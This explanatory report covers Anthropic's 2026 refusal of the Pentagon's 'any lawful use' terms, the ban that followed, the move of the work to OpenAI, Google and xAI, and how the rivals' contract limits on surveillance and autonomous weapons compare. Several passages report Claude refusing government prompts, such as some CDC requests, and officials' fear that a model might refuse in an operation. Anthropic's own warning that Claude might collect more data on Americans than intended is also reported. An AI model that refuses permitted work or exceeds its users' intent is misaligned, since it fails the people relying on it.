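# When one AI lab refuses a government demand, do its rivals take the contract?

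## What did the government demand, and why did Anthropic refuse?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These programs write text and computer code, analyse documents and, with access to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. The leading American labs include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). In 2025 the US military signed agreements with all four, so if one lab rejects its terms, a competitor may accept them. The refusal may then change who supplies the AI without changing what the military does with it.

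In the central case, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose. Rivals signed agreements with the Department, and the government punished Anthropic. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats the new name as a secondary designation, which dates from an executive order of September 2025.

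### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the agreements with the four labs on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most an average of $100 million a year. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of often heavily redacted contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the labs agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

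An AI lab can supply the military through a partner as well as through a direct award. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an early ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents, also through partners' platforms. The lab supplies the model, and the partner builds it into a product and agrees to the lab's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. In the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin found that cloud companies and the Department test each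 new Claude model before the Department approves it for operations. A dispute over Anthropic's terms could therefore disrupt Palantir's products as well as Anthropic's own contract.

The network a model runs on also matters. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the December 2025 launch of GenAI.mil, which gave service members access to Gemini for tasks such as writing documents and doing research. The platform handles "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Classified networks carry secret intelligence and operational plans, and a supplier needs security clearance to support work on them. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

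Anthropic was the first frontier lab to deploy its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses there in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Claude was still the only frontier model in the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied models for unclassified work, though xAI had just signed a contract to bring Grok into classified settings.

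### The "any lawful use" term

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses."

The Department of War (2026) made this a general policy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth ordered officials to write standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also judged that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend). From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a rule that covered every supplier. Any concession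 to Anthropic would have given the other labs a reason to ask for one too.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but continued to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its policy for military partners was already looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The ban did not cover partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine. Both restrictions had applied to Claude Gov since the Department began using it in March 2025, and the District Court found no sign that the Department had regarded them as a security problem before the dispute.

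These limits are contractual. A statute or a constitutional right binds the government whoever supplies the software. A contractual limit can be stricter than the law, but it covers only that supplier's product and lasts only as long as the contract. Amodei's example is that the government can currently buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An "any lawful use" term would let it run those records through Claude to profile people on a large scale. Anthropic's restriction would forbid that, but the government could still do it with another company's model.

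The two restrictions were also hard to enforce and depended largely on the Department keeping its word. The District Court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. If it learned of a breach, its main recourse would be to end the contract. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out the same weakness in OpenAI's later agreement.

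### The ultimatum

Starting on December 4, 2025, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

On Tuesday, February 24, Amodei met Hegseth, Michael and other senior officials at the Pentagon. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which excludes its products from covered government work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets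 the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim this time would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs without any safeguards.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also acknowledged that the Department had the right to choose another contractor, and promised a smooth handover if it did. Anthropic was refusing only to supply two uses itself, and it hoped Claude's value would persuade the Department to reconsider. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline,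 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

### The Department's case

According to a person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael argued that the government, not individual tech firms, should have the final say in how it uses the technology. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth put this in constitutional terms, saying that the commander-in-chief and the American people decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives".

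The government also had a practical argument, which is harder to dismiss. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official complained of a large gray area around both restrictions and said that the Pentagon could not work by negotiating individual uses with a supplier. For example, if an operator approves a list of targets and drones then choose when to strike, it is unclear whether a human has stayed in the loop. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would look much like a veto to a commander in the middle of an operation.

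Officials also pointed to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military used Claude through Palantir. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's role in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied it, and before the designation Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

Two courts later drew opposite conclusions about how much control Anthropic had. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. At the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one known example, from 2025, Claude refused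 some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence about the military version, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. The broader worry holds even without an example of sabotage, because the Department wants each new model soon after its release, and the lab that trains the model shapes what it will and won't do.

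In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a narrower version of the argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Department in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company continuing to supply critical software while reserving control over lawful military uses.

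### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense one day, but that current AI systems are too unreliable to power them, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He offered to work with the Department on improving reliability, and said it had not accepted. Better technology could remove this objection. It also applied to frontier models in general, so if Amodei was right, a rival's model would be dangerous in the same role.

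Amodei objected more fundamentally to surveillance, because AI can assemble scattered records that may each be harmless into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, automatically and for a whole population. Existing law did not anticipate this, so he did not regard "lawful" as an adequate safeguard. Anthropic also warned the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

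Anthropic had to decide what to sell while the government's purchases of personal data were still legal. Amodei noted bipartisan opposition to those purchases in Congress. One can argue that Congress should close the gaps in the law, and that a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute because every other supplier remains free to help.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had not affected a single government mission. This claim helps both sides. If the restrictions had not hindered the military, the Department had little reason to threaten a supplier over them. But in that case they had not yet prevented anything either, and the argument was about future uses and who would decide on them.

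The District Court declined to say who was right about that, treating it as a public policy question outside the lawsuit. It noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Department could stop using Claude and look for a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

### What would count as a replacement?

Whether the Department could find such a supplier is really three questions, and the evidence in February 2026 pointed in different directions.

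The Department had reason to be confident that a rival would sign. Five days before the meeting with Amodei, a senior administration official said that one of the other three labs had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. A source identified that lab as xAI in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

A rival lab can sign a contract and still keep limits of its own, in which case the Department has a new supplier but has not obtained everything that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was insisting on its standard for both classified and unclassified work. Officials described OpenAI and Google as more flexible than Anthropic, which does not mean that either company had agreed to the standard.

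It also matters whether a rival can do the work as well. Hegseth spoke as if vendors were interchangeable, and in his January memorandum he told program managers to build systems whose components they could replace "at commercial velocity". His own officials were less sure, and one told Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Shortly before the ultimatum, another said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now". A source who knew of the talks told Axios that Claude led in several areas of military interest, including offensive cyber operations. The source also said that officials saw Gemini as a possible replacement if Google would agree to "all lawful purposes".

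## Who took over the work, and how quickly?

xAI was the first rival to sign. On February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. The Department therefore had a second supplier for secret work before Anthropic gave its final answer, but it did not yet have a second working system. Defense officials admitted that removing and replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do everything Claude did.

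OpenAI and the Pentagon reached an agreement four days after a source told Axios that they were "not close to getting a deal". The source had said on February 23 that the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, dates the agreement to February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced it within hours of the ban, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language about surveillance to the agreement.

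Google took longer. In February, The New York Times reported that it was close to a deal, though a defense official disputed that it was much closer than OpenAI. In March, Google was still introducing Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified networks, with more sensitive ones to follow, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. By May 1, the Department had listed Google among its suppliers for classified networks.

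That list first had seven companies, and the Department added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The War Department's final version names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that xAI is included as part of SpaceX. The agreements cover networks that hold secret data and the most highly classified systems.

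Not all eight companies were substitutes for Claude. Only three, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI), had won frontier AI awards alongside Anthropic in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the cloud computing on which models run. Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, supply open models, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. A developer has little control over such a model after publishing it, so open models give the Department some protection against another refusal.

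A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The announcement gave no start dates or payment amounts, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight yet had permission to run their products on classified networks.

### How long did Claude stay in use?

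Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That period ended on August 27, counting from his announcement on February 27.

The ban came on the eve of the US war with Iran, and the military entered the war using Claude (Fortune, 2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported on March 7 that the military was still using Anthropic's models in a campaign where AI helped identify potential targets.

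In mid-March, Emil Michael told a defense conference that the Department had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks" and that Gemini would be next. He expected "minimal" disruption because people used the different models in much the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). He did not say which networks OpenAI's models ran on. The government was starting to use them through Amazon's cloud, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported.

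Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, sounded more cautious. He said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Both officials may have been right, since giving some users a second model is much easier than moving a live military operation onto it.

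The Iran operations relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In late May, almost three months after the ban, the military still relied heavily on Claude within Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

The Department reported faster progress over the summer. On June 15 it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned", that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, took the 90% to refer to classified systems. If Michael's account and the May report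 are both right, Maven switched in early or midsummer, three to five months after the ban.

These percentages are a poor measure of speed. The June figure counted workflows across the Department, while the September one apparently covered only classified work. Neither report gives the totals behind its percentage, and a workflow that summarises meeting notes might count as much as one that supports targeting. Still, the dates show that the handover ran at least two weeks past the six months Hegseth had set. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors a separate deadline, telling them to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

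On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as substitutes, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know what ran inside Maven, but he also had a commercial reason to describe the change as painless, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models and he credits that feature with driving the company's growth.

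The ban had at least one reported exception. In May, Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency, one of the Department's intelligence agencies, was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet available to the public. OpenAI could not take over that work under its existing contract, because its March amendment excluded the Department's intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

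### Why did it take months?

Replacing the model itself was easy. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". It was harder to get permission to use the new model and to rebuild what people had made with the old one.

A new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (republished in Air Force Times, 2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network "takes months and months and months". By Michael's account, Maven moved in less than half the shortest time Saunders estimated. The Department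 was fighting a war and its secretary had ordered the switch, so officials may well have rushed reviews that would normally sit in a queue. xAI and OpenAI also had approval for classified work by March.

Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the platform, a source told Reuters. Pentagon developers stood to lose the agents (models set up to carry out a series of steps by themselves) they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Department, while its competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers. In its agreement, OpenAI promised to provide engineers with security clearances to do that job.

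Users also had to relearn their tools. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts work badly and which answers need checking, but another model makes different mistakes. Kahn worried that, early in the transition, staff would watch for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. The Pentagon's early tests confirmed that models respond differently to the same prompt and that users get better results when they adapt their prompts to each model.

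Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. That was a reasonable bet in March. A judge put the government's actions on hold later that month, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation only on September 25, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Staff who did comply sometimes had no comparable replacement. One official said people were using Excel to search large datasets by hand, a task they had previously given to Claude.

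The way the military used Claude probably made it easier to replace. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting freely, and said it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace predicted in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) that substitutes would be good enough for the Department's overall aims, because military use of the technology was still at an early stage. A military that relied on one lab's agents for long chains of decisions would have more to rebuild if it switched.

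### Were the replacements as good?

The official who admitted in February that rival labs were "just behind" was on the Pentagon's side of the dispute, which makes the admission more credible. Others described a larger gap. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in late March that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could need months to come close to matching Claude for warfare. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

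By September, Michael was saying the opposite. He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". This could be true, since the rivals had released new models in the intervening six months. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and the Department was still fighting the company in court when he spoke. He gave no figures, and Grok's speed doesn't show that its answers were correct. He may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, since the Department had spent those months removing Anthropic's products.

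The Department has better evidence but may not release it. At the start of March it began asking 25 "power users", people who already used its AI tools heavily, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others. They came from five military commands around the world and worked on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Star, that some of them had expected to prefer Anthropic, but that they objected less to trying something else than the Pentagon had feared. He would not share scores or interim rankings, though he said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. That evaluation would show which models 25 people liked working with, but it would be weaker evidence of which ones made fewer mistakes in an operation.

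Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September had mixed experiences with GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at any staff product that had not been through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The second official complained mostly about access, because GenAI.mil did not let them build agents, connect the model to other software or use it inside an email inbox. The Department had announced in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so some staff evidently had tools that others lacked. A better model would not have solved the second official's problem, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well Claude's replacements perform on classified networks.

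The military also lost access to Anthropic's future models. Experts argued in the spring that Mythos was far ahead of anything from the other labs. Michael replied that he expected rivals to release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two. In August, Pentagon officials said that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI systems despite the ban, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished. That is a strong claim, because the department had excluded a leading lab and, by Michael's own forecast, would sometimes have to wait a month or two for a rival to catch up. Such a delay may be tolerable for paperwork but harmful in cyber operations.

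### Would the Department have added suppliers anyway?

Rivals would probably have taken on classified work even if Anthropic had not refused, though more slowly. Google and OpenAI were discussing such work with the Pentagon before Anthropic's final refusal. OpenAI wrote that it had held back earlier because it did not consider its safeguards ready. Kahn called the May expansion "necessary and, frankly, inevitable" and thought it overdue, since users benefit from comparing models and Anthropic had already shown the other labs how to get onto classified networks. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Oracle executive Rand Waldron traced the use of several suppliers to the government's earlier cloud computing contracts, which also gave it a choice.

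Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute over usage restrictions, because that model might have fallen behind the others. This is a sound argument for bringing in OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it doesn't explain removing Claude, since keeping Anthropic as one of several suppliers would have given the Department even more protection.

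The dispute changed the timing of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic's rivals. It began in the fall of 2025, so it may have influenced even talks that predated the refusal in February. Michael dated the alarm to January, when Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro raid. He told Hegseth that the software might fail or refuse in the next operation, and he recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on one company. He then contacted OpenAI. By late February, according to Axios, the Pentagon was speeding up its negotiations with OpenAI and Google in case it had to cut Anthropic off.

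Anthropic's refusal therefore let its rivals start classified work earlier and take over some of Claude's work, but no single rival took over all of it. Waldron said, "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers." The next lab to refuse a demand will probably have less leverage than Anthropic did in February, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, because the Department now has other models in place. The Department would still have to rebuild whatever its staff and contractors had made with the model it lost.

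## Did the rivals accept the terms that Anthropic refused?

OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term. OpenAI and Google also obtained language about surveillance and weapons, and OpenAI says it kept control over the technical limits on its models. No company has published a full contract, so it is hard to tell how much protection this adds.

OpenAI released several clauses of its agreement. It said government rules prevent it from publishing the rest because the contract covers a classified system (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). The details of Google's contract are also classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the known terms to an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. xAI did not respond when Axios asked about its agreement. Anthropic's draft is also secret,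 but Amodei and press accounts of the negotiations have described what the company wanted.

| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Military uses outside the two restrictions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance, including bulk analysis of purchased data | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance |
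| Autonomous weapons | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Ban on independently directing them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic would keep a say | Mainly the government | The government; Google has no veto |
| Technical safeguards | Limits trained into Claude | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters | Google helps change its filters at the government's request |
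| Where the model runs | Classified networks, partly through other companies' platforms | Cloud only | Classified networks; details secret |
| Company staff | Engineers working with the military | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances | Not public |
| If the government breaks the terms | Anthropic could end the contract | OpenAI could end the contract | Not public |

### OpenAI's first agreement

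On the evening of February 26, the day Amodei publicly refused, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines against using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he also wrote that he would seek a contract covering every use except illegal ones and those "unsuited to cloud deployments". His examples of excluded uses were autonomous weapons for attack and surveillance inside the US.

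Altman shared Anthropic's aims but already had a different way of pursuing them. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even to legal uses, while Altman's wording relied on the law and on where the model would run.

Altman was already negotiating when he wrote the memo. He had called Emil Michael on February 25, and within a day the two had a rough framework, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Under it, OpenAI would accept "all lawful purposes" and could add its own technical guardrails. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

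OpenAI announced the agreement with three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The clauses it published were narrower. The Department had to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (which restricts government searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other named authorities. It could not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The Department also could not use the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

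Both clauses rely mostly on rules that already bound the Department. If no law or policy requires a human to control a weapon, the weapons clause does not cover it. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that Altman's public commitment was similar to that policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's ban. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, pointed to the word "direct", which would let OpenAI's model be part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model did not make the final decision.

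The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared such terms to "weasel words" and asked who would decide what "unconstrained" meant. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company of agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing".

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that naming the laws protected the company if the government later changed them. OpenAI's statement also promised that use of its models would have to meet today's standards even if the law or Department policy changed. That would add to existing law, but no sentence in the published clauses plainly does it. Apart from the years in the names of statutes, the only date in the clauses is that of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite for its testing requirements.

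Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the Department can change its policies whenever it wants and that the excerpt did not require it to keep the current ones. He was less critical of the surveillance clause, which seemed to him to bind the Department to existing interpretations of the law.

### The March amendment

Altman admitted within a day or so that the deal "was definitely rushed". On March 2, as customers and employees protested, he told staff that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. He had also gone back to Michael to rework the contract.

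The amendment's first sentence prohibits the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. The original clause had mentioned only "private information", which, as Axios pointed out, left the Department free to use location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

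*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bullock calling the new text "a significant improvement" on surveillance. Bullock added that the text did not address autonomous weapons and did not claim to. When Axios reported the wording, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to it but had not formally signed it.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, found two weaknesses in the amendment. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she argued that "consistent with applicable laws" ties the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets, and that "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that the model produces as a by-product of another task. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this was "the get out of jail free card right there."

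It is also unclear whether the contract excludes intelligence agencies. Mulligan said it excluded the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But OpenAI published no clause containing this exclusion, which it said the Department had "affirmed". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as that for the war with Iran.

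### What did Google and xAI accept?

Google's opening position was close to Anthropic's. In mid-April it asked for terms banning domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). Later that month it agreed to allow use for any lawful government purpose.

The contract includes a statement that the military "should not" use Google's AI to watch Americans en masse or to run autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a duty in a contract. The oversight condition could also apply to surveillance, which would allow the Pentagon to carry out mass surveillance with appropriate supervision. Anthropic had objected to Pentagon drafts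 that qualified commitments with "as appropriate", because the phrase would let the Pentagon reinterpret them later.

Google also gave up more control than OpenAI says it did. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's deal gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist, who complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

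Google can still decline to work on individual projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But the veto clause suggests that Google has no similar choice about how the military uses Gemini.

Much less is known about xAI, which accepted "all lawful use" in classified systems. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, wrote on X that the Department's contracts cite certain existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and xAI had both taken a compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected." If so, xAI's contract contains some limits on paper. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government,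 "We'll do whatever you want." This was a competitor's guess and is not evidence of what the contract contains.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also agreed to terms like these, according to Fortune (2026).

### A test case: bought location data

Suppose the Department has bought phone location data from a data broker. A military analyst asks the model to list every phone that was near an Ohio arms factory on a certain day and work out where each owner lives. The analyst is looking for a foreign spy, but almost everyone in the data is American.

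The Department would probably consider this lawful. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get someone's location data from a phone company. But according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded in an internal memo that the decision does not require a warrant for data that is for sale.

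In the final talks, Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. In return, it wanted a legally binding guarantee that the government would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon rejected the offer.

Amodei told staff in a memo that the Pentagon had offered, late in the negotiations, to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to The Decoder. He wrote the memo within hours of the ban and apologised for it after it leaked, Anthropic said in March. But The New York Times and The Atlantic also reported that bulk data was the final sticking point. Michael thought Anthropic's two concerns were "red herrings", according to Pirate Wires.

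Under OpenAI's original terms, the Department would have had a good argument for going ahead. Its lawyers could say that data on open sale is not "private information", or that the analyst had complied with every law the contract named. A search limited to one factory on one day is also not obviously "unconstrained". OpenAI's spokesperson said the agreement already prevented the government from analysing Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to a report carried by techyes. But OpenAI then negotiated new language about purchased data, which suggests the old language had left room for doubt.

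**The amended terms** appear to forbid the request, since the analyst would be using commercially acquired data to track Americans. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Carson sketches how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could get around them. FISA defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so analysing records the government has already bought might not count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time, while the analyst asked a single question about a single day, and that the analyst was after a spy and never intended to surveil Americans. Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if the Department carried it out in good faith.

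Under Google's reported terms, the Department would only need to decide that this was not mass surveillance, or perhaps that its oversight was appropriate. Google could object to the decision but could not veto it.

### Can software enforce what the contract leaves open?

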